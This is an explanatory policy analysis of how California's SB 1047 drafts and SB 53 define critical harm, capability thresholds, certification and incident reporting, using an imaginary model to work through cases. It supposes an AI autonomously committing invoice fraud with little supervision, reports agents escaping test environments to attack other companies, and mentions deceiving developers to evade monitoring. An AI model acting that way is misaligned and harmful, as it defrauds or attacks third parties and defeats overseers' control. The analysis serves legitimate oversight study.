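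Under the earlier texts, the Attorney General could seek a penalty from a developer for a poor protocol even if its model had caused no harm. One argument against this is that nobody yet knows which precautions work, so the state might punish a company for departing from practices that later prove useless. Supporters can reply that penalties after a disaster come too late for the victims and may be too small to deter developers. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $20 million, while the monetary threshold for a critical harm was $500 million.

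The August text accepted most of Anthropic's request. A developer could face these penalties only for a violation that caused death or bodily harm, damaged property, led to theft, or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A company that released a model without publishing any protocol would owe no penalty if no such harm or risk resulted.

However, the harm that triggered a penalty did not have to be a critical harm. The provision set no minimum for property damage, so if a violation caused $40,000 of damage to a customer's equipment, the Attorney General could in principle have sought the full 10 percent.

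The Attorney General could still act before harm occurred in some cases, by seeking a penalty for an imminent threat or a court order against a violation. Calvin noted that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, and that the August text no longer named shutdown or deletion of a model as remedies. After a harm, the Attorney General could also recover damages, including punitive damages. These could far exceed the capped penalties, so they would have been the stronger deterrent for a company able to pay them.

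### How supporters and critics judged the result

Anthropic, which had obtained much of what it wanted, gave the bill cautious support in August. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and would probably do more good than harm. The quotation appears in techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*, a copy of a news report.

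Mowshowitz, who favored the bill, thought some of the changes were plain improvements and others gave up a little safety to satisfy objectors. He still called it the best light-touch bill that anyone was going to get. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that two former OpenAI employees, arguing against the company's opposition, called the bill's requirements "extremely light-touch" and wrote that OpenAI claimed to follow most of them voluntarily. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterized its position.

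The amendments did not win over everyone. TechRepublic reports that eight of California's 52 members of Congress signed a letter warning of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". The limits on penalties lend some support to the complaint about public safety, because a careless company could have ignored several duties with little penalty until something went wrong. For the same reason, the limits weaken the complaint about the economy.

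Advocates of open models, which anyone can download, had a different objection. Critics quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) said developers would have to be able to shut down a model and all its derivatives, which is impossible once other people have copies. Their criticisms described either an earlier version of the bill or provisions it never contained. The enrolled text required a shutdown only of models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer, and the vague performance benchmarks they also criticized had been removed on June 5.

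Their objection is stronger when applied to the ban on release. The developer of an open model has to consider what others will do with copies it cannot recall, and it cannot rely on filters that those users can remove. It might therefore have to withhold a model that a competitor could lawfully offer through a website. Supporters could reply that the open release is more dangerous.

Press summaries of the final text also differed. CalMatters (2024) described a duty to test powerful models for their "ability to enable critical harm to society", which fits the assessment before use but omits the judgment about risk. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, wrote that companies had to "make sure their technology doesn't cause major harm". That overstates the bill, whose main standard was reasonable care.

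## One model tested and certified under four texts

Kestrel is an imaginary AI model with an imaginary developer and imaginary test results. The developer trains it with 2 × 10^26 operations. At 75 cents per 10^18 operations, the computing power costs $150 million, which makes Kestrel a covered model under the February, June 5, June 20 and enrolled texts of SB 1047. The example ignores the stray words "in 2024" in the February threshold, which Wiener later removed. Data, failed runs and other non-labor costs add $30 million.

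Kestrel's training starts on February 1, 2026, and ends on June 1. The developer finishes judging its test results on June 15, lets its own researchers use the model from July 1, and opens it to the public through a website on September 1. This section applies each text in turn as if it were the law throughout these months.

The developer runs two tests. In the attack test, an operator tells Kestrel to break into a copy of a power company's network. In the laboratory test, novice teams attempt a harmless stand-in for one step in making a pathogen. Control groups attempt the same tasks without any covered model.

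| Successes in 100 attempts | No covered model | Kestrel, safeguards removed | Kestrel, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack test | 5 | 40 | 7 |
| Laboratory test | 10 | 35 | 12 |

The safeguards are Kestrel's training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on its answers, and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. Anyone with a copy of the model could remove the refusals with $2,000 of fine-tuning.

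No version of the bill set a passing score, so the developer chooses its own. The developer treats 20 more successes than the control group, on either test, as a hazardous capability. It leaves a safety margin of 5, so a model passes only if it adds fewer than 15 successes on each test. Kestrel adds 35 successes on one test and 25 on the other with its safeguards removed, but 2 on each with them on.

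### What the developer tests and signs

#### February

Before training Kestrel, the developer must decide whether it can make a positive safety determination. It cannot, because Kestrel will be more capable than any model already cleared and cannot be tested before it exists. The developer therefore takes on the full set of safeguards and may start training unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains. Being unable to make the determination is not a violation, and the developer files nothing.

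After training, the developer runs the two tests. Only the scores with the safeguards removed count, because the definition included any capability outside experts could bring out. Kestrel fails both, but the developer can still release it on September 1 if the safeguards are reasonable and no unreasonable risk remains.

The chief technology officer then signs an annual certificate on a date set by the Frontier Model Division. In the February text, the perjury clause covered only the certificate for a positive determination, a finding made before training that a model was harmless. The officer who signed for Kestrel therefore did not do so under penalty of perjury, though other laws against false filings might still have applied.

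A first violation could cost the developer $18 million, or 10 percent of the $180 million in non-labor costs. The Attorney General could obtain this penalty without showing any harm, and the bill said the Attorney General "shall" sue on reasonable cause.

#### June 5

The forecast before training is now optional, and the developer skips it. After training, the developer must test whether Kestrel qualifies for the limited duty exemption, and safeguards still don't count in the model's favor.

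This test uses a different control group, because attackers could now be assumed to have exempt covered models. Suppose novices with those models succeed 18 times in 100 on the laboratory test. Kestrel then adds 17 successes instead of 25, which is below the hazardous level but inside the safety margin, so it fails for coming close to a hazardous capability. Exempt models make no difference to the attack test, where Kestrel still adds 35.

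The laboratory result is also uncertain. With 100 attempts in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 17 extra successes is about 5 to 29, so the same result could come from a model that should pass or from one well above the hazardous level. With 1,000 attempts in each group, the interval would be about 13 to 21 extra successes per 100 attempts. The new standard of "reasonable assurance" did not specify how narrow the interval had to be.

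The developer must now certify Kestrel's test methods and results even though the model failed. If the 90-day deadline runs from the decision on June 15, this certificate is due by September 13. The developer must then submit a certificate every year, and the June 5 version of the bill puts both kinds under penalty of perjury. The maximum civil penalty for a first violation falls to $15 million because it is now based only on the computing cost. The state still does not have to show harm.

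#### June 20

The exemption is gone, so the developer must meet the bill's duties however Kestrel scores on tests. The protocol the developer writes before training must instead give reasonable assurance about the risk from Kestrel and its derivatives, and name tests and results that would support that assurance.

Before using Kestrel, the developer must assess whether it is "reasonably capable of causing" a critical harm. The attack test is relevant because Kestrel carries out the break-in itself. The laboratory test is not relevant on a strict reading, because Kestrel only helps people in that test, but the protocol's tests must still cover that kind of help.

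The developer can open the website even after a finding that Kestrel is capable of causing a disaster, as long as there is no unreasonable risk that Kestrel "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The developer must file a certificate under penalty of perjury by October 1, thirty days after release, and another every year. The certificates do not have to include the detailed test results.

The maximum civil penalty was probably still $15 million, because the June 5 version of the bill had already replaced the older measure and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection left enforcement for later negotiations. The committee's summary still described the penalty as a share of development cost excluding labor, which would again give $18 million.

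#### The enrolled text

The developer must publish its protocol, with any permitted redactions, before training starts on February 1. Under the enrolled text, it can wait until after training to settle the specific tests.

The developer must finish the capability assessment and record the tests by July 1, because its researchers' use of Kestrel now triggers these requirements. Both tests are relevant because the assessment covers causing and materially enabling a critical harm. By July 1, two months before the public release, the developer must also be satisfied that there is no unreasonable risk that Kestrel "will" cause or materially enable such a harm.

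The first statement of compliance is due by July 31. An officer signs it, but not under penalty of perjury. The developer must also hire an outside auditor in 2026. A first violation can still cost the developer $15 million, but only if it causes harm or creates an imminent threat.

| | February | June 5 | June 20 | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tests must establish | Whether Kestrel has, or comes close to, a hazardous capability | The same, compared with exempt models | Whether it poses an unreasonable risk, and whether it is capable of causing a critical harm | Whether it poses an unreasonable risk, and whether it is capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm |
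| Score that removes most duties | Below 15 extra successes, safeguards removed | Below 15 extra successes, safeguards removed | None | None |
| Kestrel's score | 35 and 25: fails | 35 and 17: fails | No pass mark | No pass mark |
| Condition for release | Reasonable safeguards and no unreasonable risk | Reasonable safeguards and no unreasonable risk | Reasonable safeguards and no unreasonable risk | Reasonable care over safeguards and no unreasonable risk |
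| What an officer or the company signs | Annual certificate | Certificate with test results, then annual certificates | First certificate, then annual certificates | First statement, then annual statements |
| First deadline | Set by the division | September 13, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | July 31, 2026 |
| Perjury clause for Kestrel | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum first civil penalty | $18 million | $15 million | Probably $15 million | $15 million |
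| Penalty possible without harm or imminent threat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The enrolled text also swapped the conditions for penalties and injunctions. Suppose the developer releases Kestrel with a filter that does not work, and nobody has yet exploited it. Under the June 5 text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty at once, but could have obtained an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The enrolled text required harm or an imminent threat for a penalty but not for an injunction. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) describes a court order to fix "an egregious vulnerability" before any critical harm as one possible use of the injunction power. The ordinary limits on injunctions would still have applied.

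### When Kestrel's safeguards counted

Before June 20, safeguards could count, but not toward the exemption. To qualify for it, a developer had to allow for changes after training, and those listed in the bill included the removal of safeguards. Kestrel's 2 extra successes with safeguards on were therefore irrelevant to the exemption.

Safeguards did matter to the protocol, which could rely on them if they were good, and to the ban on release, which applied only if an unreasonable risk remained. But even with good safeguards, the developer could not skip the capability tests, because the protocol had to identify tests for a hazardous capability.

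From June 20 safeguards entered the main test, which concerned risk. Kestrel's scores are only part of the evidence that this test requires. Suppose that ten criminal groups a year use the website to plan an attack, and that one group in twenty gets around the safeguards completely. Kestrel raises that group's chance of success by 35 percentage points and the others' by 2. The average increase is:

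(0.95 × 2) + (0.05 × 35) = 3.65 percentage points

Ten groups would then carry out about 0.37 additional successful attacks a year. If one success in fifty caused a critical harm, the risk would be about 0.7 percent a year. Almost half of that risk would come from the few groups that defeat the safeguards, so the 2 extra successes in the test understate the danger.

If the developer let anyone download Kestrel, all ten groups could remove the refusals. The same calculation gives 7 percent a year, almost ten times as much, although the model's underlying capability hasn't changed.

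But the developer measured only the success rates. It guessed the number of groups, the share that defeat the safeguards, and the share of attacks that become disasters. Doubling all three guesses would raise the figure from 0.7 percent a year to about 4 percent. The bill did not say whether 0.7 percent was reasonable.

Under the enrolled text, the testing procedure takes safeguards into account "as appropriate", but the text did not say whether the separate assessment of what Kestrel is "reasonably capable" of doing should do the same. The developer could argue that the relevant model is the one on its website, which succeeds 7 times in 100. But the assessment probably also covers the model without its safeguards, because otherwise it would largely repeat the risk evaluation, so a cautious developer would record scores with and without safeguards.

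### Four disasters, classified under each text

In the table, "yes" means the developer had to guard against the harm. Under the February and June 5 texts, the harm had to be on the list and pass the counterfactual test. Under the later texts, it had to meet the definition of critical harm.

| Outcome | February | June 5 | June 20 | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack on hospitals kills 300 people and costs $200 million | Probably, through the catch-all | Probably, through the catch-all | Yes | Yes |
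| Kestrel, acting on its own, commits a $600 million fraud | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| A man kills 200 people with a chemical weapon, using help he could easily have found online | No | No | No | No |
| A fine-tuned copy attacks the power grid and does $700 million of damage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

#### The hospital attack

A criminal group gets past Kestrel's safeguards and has it carry out the attack. The damage is $200 million, which is below the early texts' threshold, so the Attorney General would have had to rely on the catch-all for "other" threats of comparable severity.

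The developer could object that the bill had already set the threshold for cyberattacks at $500 million, so an attack that caused less damage did not count as an "other" threat. The Attorney General could answer that, under the weapons entry, mass casualties were severe enough without any financial loss. The Attorney General has the better argument, since otherwise hundreds of deaths would have fallen outside the bill simply because the attacker used a computer.

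From June 20, the deaths alone were enough. The enrolled text also required that a model conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it, and Kestrel met this requirement.

#### The fraud

A customer connects Kestrel to its billing software and tells it to raise revenue. With almost nobody checking its work, Kestrel sends false invoices to 60,000 small businesses, which pay an average of $10,000 each.

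A person who did this on purpose would violate the Penal Code, so the fraud fits the February entry on autonomous conduct. It also fits the June 5 entry, which assumed the necessary mental state and included theft of property. The developer's best defense is the counterfactual test. Models too small to fall under the bill can also write invoices, so the developer could argue that the fraud would not have been significantly more difficult without a covered model.

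The June 20 text required conduct that would be a serious or violent felony. California's Penal Code lists serious felonies in section 1192.7 and violent felonies in section 667.5. Neither list includes fraud or ordinary grand theft, however large the sum. Grand theft involving a firearm is a serious felony, but theft using false invoices is not.

Only the catch-all could still cover the fraud. The loss is larger than the $500 million used elsewhere in the definition, so its severity is comparable. But the catch-all covered only grave harms to "public safety and security", and a fraud that injures nobody and damages no critical system fits those words poorly. A court might also have hesitated to use the catch-all to cover a kind of crime that the specific entry left out.

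The enrolled text covered the fraud again, since fraud requires intent and causes property loss. The developer could no longer rely on the earlier comparison with smaller models, because Kestrel itself caused the harm.

These classifications would have affected the developer's work long before any fraud. Neither of Kestrel's two tests would reveal a tendency to cheat customers. Under every text except perhaps that of June 20, the developer would also have needed to test how Kestrel behaves with access to money and little supervision.

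#### The chemical weapon

Kestrel gives the man instructions that he could have found on an ordinary website in an afternoon. The deaths fit the weapons entry in every text, but each text had a rule that excluded this case.

The attack fails the early texts' counterfactual test because it would not have been significantly more difficult without Kestrel. Kestrel still has a hazardous capability under those texts because of its test scores, but the attacker did not use it. The June 20 text excluded harms from information that was otherwise publicly accessible, and the enrolled text kept a narrower exclusion that still covers this website. The catch-all cannot cover the attack either, because the counterfactual test and the later exclusions applied to the whole list of harms.

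If Kestrel instead produced the instructions by synthesizing 300 specialist papers, which a novice could not have done, the harm counts under the February, June 5 and enrolled texts. It arguably does not count under the June 20 text, because every paper was public.

#### The fine-tuned copy

The developer licenses a copy of Kestrel to a business customer. One of the customer's contractors spends $2,000 to remove the copy's refusals, connects it to hacking tools and attacks the grid. At the prices in this example, $2,000 buys about 2.7 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/75,000 of the number used to train Kestrel originally.

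The February text treated any modified copy as a derivative model. The contractor's copy was far below the limits in the later texts, which for Kestrel were 5 × 10^25 operations on June 5 and 3 × 10^25 on June 20. Kestrel's developer was therefore responsible for guarding against this harm under all three texts.

The enrolled text is less clear, because its definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Law firms disagreed about the clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated the bill's wording, which covers fine-tuning that uses no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, described the limit as "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, which contradicts the text and would turn the definition of a derivative into the definition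 of a new covered model.

Under the literal wording, a fine-tuned copy would be a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $22.5 million, the price of 3 × 10^25 operations at 75 cents per 10^18. A copy that cost more to fine-tune would be a covered model in its own right. The contractor's copy, fine-tuned for $2,000, would be neither. If computing prices fell to 25 cents per 10^18 operations, no copy could be a derivative, because 3 × 10^25 operations would cost only $7.5 million, less than the $10 million minimum.

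The Attorney General would have had two ways around this. Kestrel itself may have "materially enabled" the attack, since the contractor could hardly have trained such a model from scratch for $2,000. The definition of a derivative also included a copy "combined with other software", and the contractor had connected the copy to hacking tools. A court would probably have counted the harm on one of these grounds.

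Suppose the contractor's employer instead spends $30 million to fine-tune the copy with 4 × 10^25 operations. Under the June 5 text, the fine-tuned model was still a derivative of Kestrel, because the fine-tuning fell below the 25 percent limit. Under the June 20 and enrolled texts, it was a new covered model, so the employer took on a developer's duties.

### Which changes came from the new definition

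One way to isolate the definition's effect is to change only that part of the June 5 text, using the June 20 definition of "critical harm." The exemption would then go to models that lack the capability to cause or enable a critical harm.

Kestrel would still not qualify for the exemption. The new definition dropped the paragraph about outside experts, but the exemption separately required developers to allow for changes after training. The developer would still need the safeguards and file the same certificates on the same dates, with the same perjury clause and maximum penalty.

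But the bill would classify the disasters differently. The hospital attack would no longer depend on the catch-all, the fraud would probably no longer count, and the synthesis of 300 papers would arguably become exempt. The counterfactual test would also be gone, so the developer would no longer have to compare Kestrel with a control group. The word "materially" made that comparison useful again in August.

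If the legislature had instead kept the June 5 definition and made only the other June 20 edits, the fraud would still have been covered. Under either definition, those other edits would have removed the rule against starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained, made the first certificate due on October 1 instead of September 13, and dropped the requirement that the certificate include detailed test results.

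The end of the exemption had little direct effect on Kestrel, which never qualified for it. It would have affected Merlin more. Merlin is another imaginary model of the same size, but with its safeguards removed it adds only 3 successes on the attack test and 6 on the laboratory test. Before June 20, Merlin's developer could claim the exemption after training and stop filing annual certificates. From June 20, the developer had to keep filing them and later pay for audits, although Merlin had not changed.

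The larger role for safeguards is harder to attribute to the new definition. The two changes arrived together, and the committee presented them as one reframing of the bill, but a definition based on harm does not require a test based on risk. The committee could have required developers to show that their models, with safeguards removed, lack the capability to cause or enable a critical harm. The assessment before use came close to that, and if a court had read it to cover the unprotected model, Kestrel's filter would not have counted in its favor.

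The August edits also had separate effects. The reworded exclusion brought the synthesis of 300 papers back within the definition, which by then covered the fraud again too. Removing the perjury penalty changed the legal risk for the officer who signs, and the new conditions for penalties changed what the state could do about a violation that had harmed no one.

Reasonable care changed how a court would judge the developer's testing. Suppose companies with similar models make 1,000 attempts per test while Kestrel's developer makes 100. Under the reasonable assurance standard, the dispute would be whether 100 attempts give enough confidence. Under the reasonable care standard in the enrolled text, the Attorney General could also cite the rivals' practice as evidence of carelessness. The same argument would have been available if the bill had kept the term "hazardous capability".

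## SB 53: capability thresholds beside a harm definition

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's bill on large AI models, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law defines the danger by its outcome, as SB 1047 did from June 2024 onward, but it also requires the largest developers to describe how they judge whether a model's capabilities are dangerous.

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large frontier developers have to describe capability thresholds. The examples below assume that the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model, is one of them.

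### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), calls its central danger a "catastrophic risk". The definition has three parts, all of which must be met:

- **Likelihood.** The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- **Outcome.** The developer's work with the model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.
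- **Conduct.** In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight. In the last case the act must be a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) summarizes the definition as any of three things: at least 50 deaths, a chemical or biological weapon, or losses above $1 billion from theft or damage. This lists the weapons as a separate kind of catastrophe, but in the law they are one of the ways a catastrophe can happen, so a nerve agent that injured 30 people and did little damage would not qualify.

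SB 53's outcome is more exact than SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties". It is also harder to meet, because the dollar threshold is twice as high and the list has no catch-all. In the Kestrel example, the $600 million fraud and the $700 million attack on the power grid would not meet it unless they also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

The oversight condition excludes another group of cases. If a criminal gang directs Kestrel step by step through an attack on hospitals and 300 patients die, the model has arguably acted under meaningful human supervision, even if it did nearly all the technical work. The enrolled text of SB 1047 would have covered that attack.

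These limits matter less for testing than for deciding, after an incident, whether the law required a report. No test can show whether a blackout would cost $700 million or $1.2 billion, so the developer has to examine much the same abilities whichever figure is in the law.

SB 53 also excludes information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). This exclusion covers a textbook page, but probably not instructions that a model assembles from 300 specialist papers, because nobody has published those instructions in a similar form.

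### How capability thresholds entered the bill

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to give expert-level help with a weapon, conduct or assist in a cyberattack, commit certain crimes with limited human intervention, or evade control. It defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of deaths or damage on a large scale from an incident "involving a dangerous capability".

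The July 2025 wording of SB 53 avoided a difficulty in the first version of SB 1047, which included the size of the disaster in its definition of the capability. A tester could check whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen without first estimating how many people would die, because the number of deaths was part of the definition of the risk instead.

SB 53 required developers to disclose their testing procedures and precautions, but not yet how much capability they considered too much. In its analysis for a July 16 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which had rewritten SB 1047's definition a year earlier, argued that a description of tests and precautions might not reveal enough about what the models could do.

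The committee pointed to what companies were already publishing. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold", which meant that later versions might soon reach a "critical capability level" for cyberattacks. Google defined that level as help significant enough to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models reported that they were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "high risk threshold". (A model card or system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests.)

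Both companies based their thresholds on a model's capability, regardless of whether anyone carried out an attack or how many people it would hurt. The committee gave two reasons for putting such thresholds into the bill: they show when a developer believes precautions become necessary, and outside experts can check the developer's account by testing a model against the same threshold.

Wiener agreed to the committee's amendments. By September, however, the bill had lost much of what they added.

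| Subject | Amendments of July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Capability as a defined term | "Dangerous capability" | None; most of the listed acts are now part of "catastrophic risk" |
| Thresholds in the developer's published plan | The thresholds, how the developer tests for them and what it will do if a model reaches one | How the developer "approaches" defining and assessing its thresholds and applying precautions |
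| Report at release | Whether the model has reached a threshold, and what the developer did about it | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | A reportable incident | Not on the list of incidents |
| Repeating the assessments | How far outsiders can reproduce them | Nothing |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), for a September 11 hearing, attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns". Its list of changes includes the "collapsing" of the dangerous capabilities definition into that of catastrophic risk. The drafters did this partly by replacing the capacity to "provide" expert-level assistance with an incident in which a model is "providing" it. They also dropped the words about assisting in a cyberattack, so an attack that people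 supervise now probably falls outside the law.

The concept of capability remained after its definition was removed. The September analysis still describes each act on the list as "a capability" that used to require expert knowledge, and the enacted law requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The definition of the harm therefore determines which capabilities a developer must look for, and the developer decides what level of each is too high.

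The word "approaches" leaves room for evasion. A developer might write that a panel of experts sets its thresholds and reviews them every year, without publishing them. The Attorney General could argue that nobody can understand an approach to thresholds without knowing what the thresholds are. The July wording, which required "specific detail", would have made that argument much easier to win.

### Disclosure instead of certification

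Under SB 53 a large developer has to produce up to four kinds of document.

| Document | What it covers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Thresholds, precautions, security, use of outside evaluators and other procedures | The public | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Transparency report | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public | Before or at release |
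| Internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | The state Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | A "critical safety incident" | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer may publish the transparency report as part of a system card.

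SB 53 does not require developers to state in any of these documents that a model lacks a dangerous capability, as SB 1047 did in the certificate for its exemption. It also does not require them to state that the remaining risk is reasonable, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

Suppose Kestrel's developer publishes a framework with a threshold of 20 additional successes in 100 attempts. With its safeguards removed, Kestrel adds 35 successes on one test and 25 on the other, but with them on it stays far below the threshold on both. The developer can publish both sets of results in a system card, explain that it considers the safeguards good enough, and release the model. The decision to release rests on a judgment about risk, but a reader who disagrees with that judgment can still use the results without safeguards as a finding about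 capability.

SB 53 does require a large developer to comply with its framework. If the framework promises that an outside laboratory will test the filters before any release, and the developer skips that test, the Attorney General can seek a penalty even if nobody has been hurt. SB 1047's final text would have required harm or an imminent threat first. But the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, compared with $15 million for a first violation involving Kestrel under SB 1047.

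This arrangement rewards caution in writing the framework more than caution in building the model, because a company can break a precise promise but can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures." A developer can also change its framework. Kestrel's developer could raise its threshold from 20 additional successes to 40, which Kestrel does not reach, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be good. Rivals, journalists and legislators could see the change, and the law relies on their reaction.

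SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. In one respect this is stricter than the perjury clause in earlier versions of SB 1047, which applied only to people who knew that what they signed was false. A company could violate SB 53 if an executive sincerely announces that a model is harmless based on a careless test. The penalty is civil, however, and the penalty section names only large frontier developers, even though smaller ones must obey the same rule.

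The case for disclosure is that nobody knows where the thresholds should be. A legislature that fixed them in 2025 might have chosen badly, whereas published thresholds let outsiders compare companies and learn. But each company sets its own test and then grades the result. The committee raised this problem in July, when it compared developers who assess themselves without independent oversight to students grading their own exams. It proposed audits in response, but they were dropped from the bill.

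### What a laboratory trial measured

The OpenAI threshold that the committee cited depends on whether a model can help a novice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this kind of help in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 76 used the internet alone, and 77 used the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

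The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged success without knowing which group a participant belonged to.

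The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) did so, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from what people had feared.

Nine successes among 153 people are too few to measure a modest effect well, so the researchers also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate reduction, no effect, or more than a doubling. Participants with AI models also got further through the procedures,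 with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

A developer that wanted to use this trial under SB 53 would have to make several choices that the law leaves open. If it set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate, the trial's central estimate would be below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval would be above it. One developer could honestly report that the models had not reached the threshold, and a more cautious one could honestly report that it could not rule out that they had.

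The developer could also choose a different kind of test. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The same models that made no significant difference to who completed the core tasks might cross a threshold based on those tests. The participants' transcripts suggest that one reason the models didn't help significantly is that they often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, which a novice had little chance of noticing.

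The trial measured capability but left most of the question of risk open. The researchers used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the results are closer to Kestrel's scores with its safeguards removed than to what an ordinary customer would experience. The trial also cannot show how many people would try to make a virus, or how often a finished virus would lead to more than 50 deaths. A developer needs some estimate of both, and of how its safeguards change the results, before it can call a risk "foreseeable and material".

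The trial's comparison group provides a measure of how much harder the work is without the model, which SB 1047's counterfactual test required. SB 53 has no explicit test of this kind, but a model that adds nothing to what the internet provides could hardly "materially contribute" to a disaster. The null result is reassuring only about the models and users the trial covered. Models have improved since mid-2025, and the trial did not include trained biologists or teams.

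### Cyberattacks below the reporting threshold

In 2026 the opposite problem appeared when models demonstrated a dangerous capability outside a test without causing a catastrophe. CalMatters reported in September that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies and websites.

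Such an attack can match the conduct in SB 53's definition almost exactly, because a model evades control and carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But it is reportable as a catastrophe that has happened only if it also injures or kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Loss of control of a model and theft of a model are each reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury.

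CalMatters concludes that the law covers only incidents with deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. But the law also has a category that requires no injury, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This might cover an agent that hid its activity from the people running a test, but an agent that only found a gap in its test environment's restrictions may not have deceived anyone.

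The July 2025 amendments would have covered more incidents. They included a loss of control that damaged property, with no minimum amount, so an attack that wrecked a company's files would probably have qualified. They also included the first time a model reached one of the developer's own thresholds. A developer with a threshold for autonomous hacking would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering that a model had reached it, possibly before any escape. The changes made by September 2025 limited several categories to incidents that cause harm, which removed most of the early warning.

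The reports on internal use may fill part of the gap. If an escape leads a developer to conclude that its internal use of a model poses a catastrophic risk, it must include that assessment in its next summary for the Office of Emergency Services. But the summary can be three months away, and it stays confidential.

### Enforcement and proposals in late 2026

On September 18, 2026, Newsom responded to the attacks with an order asking state agencies how to widen incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked how the state could require independent verification of the frameworks that developers publish under SB 53.

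Newsom had just signed two laws on AI auditing. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Despite the headline, neither law seems to require a developer to hire an auditor for its SB 53 framework, since Newsom, in his order, was still looking for a way to require that.

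The agencies responded with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated November 16. It mainly proposes that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Depending on how specific the standards were, developers could lose much of their freedom to choose their own thresholds and evidence.

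The testers' independence would then matter more. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a staff member at METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. It would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, although developers still would not have to report incidents that the definition leaves out.

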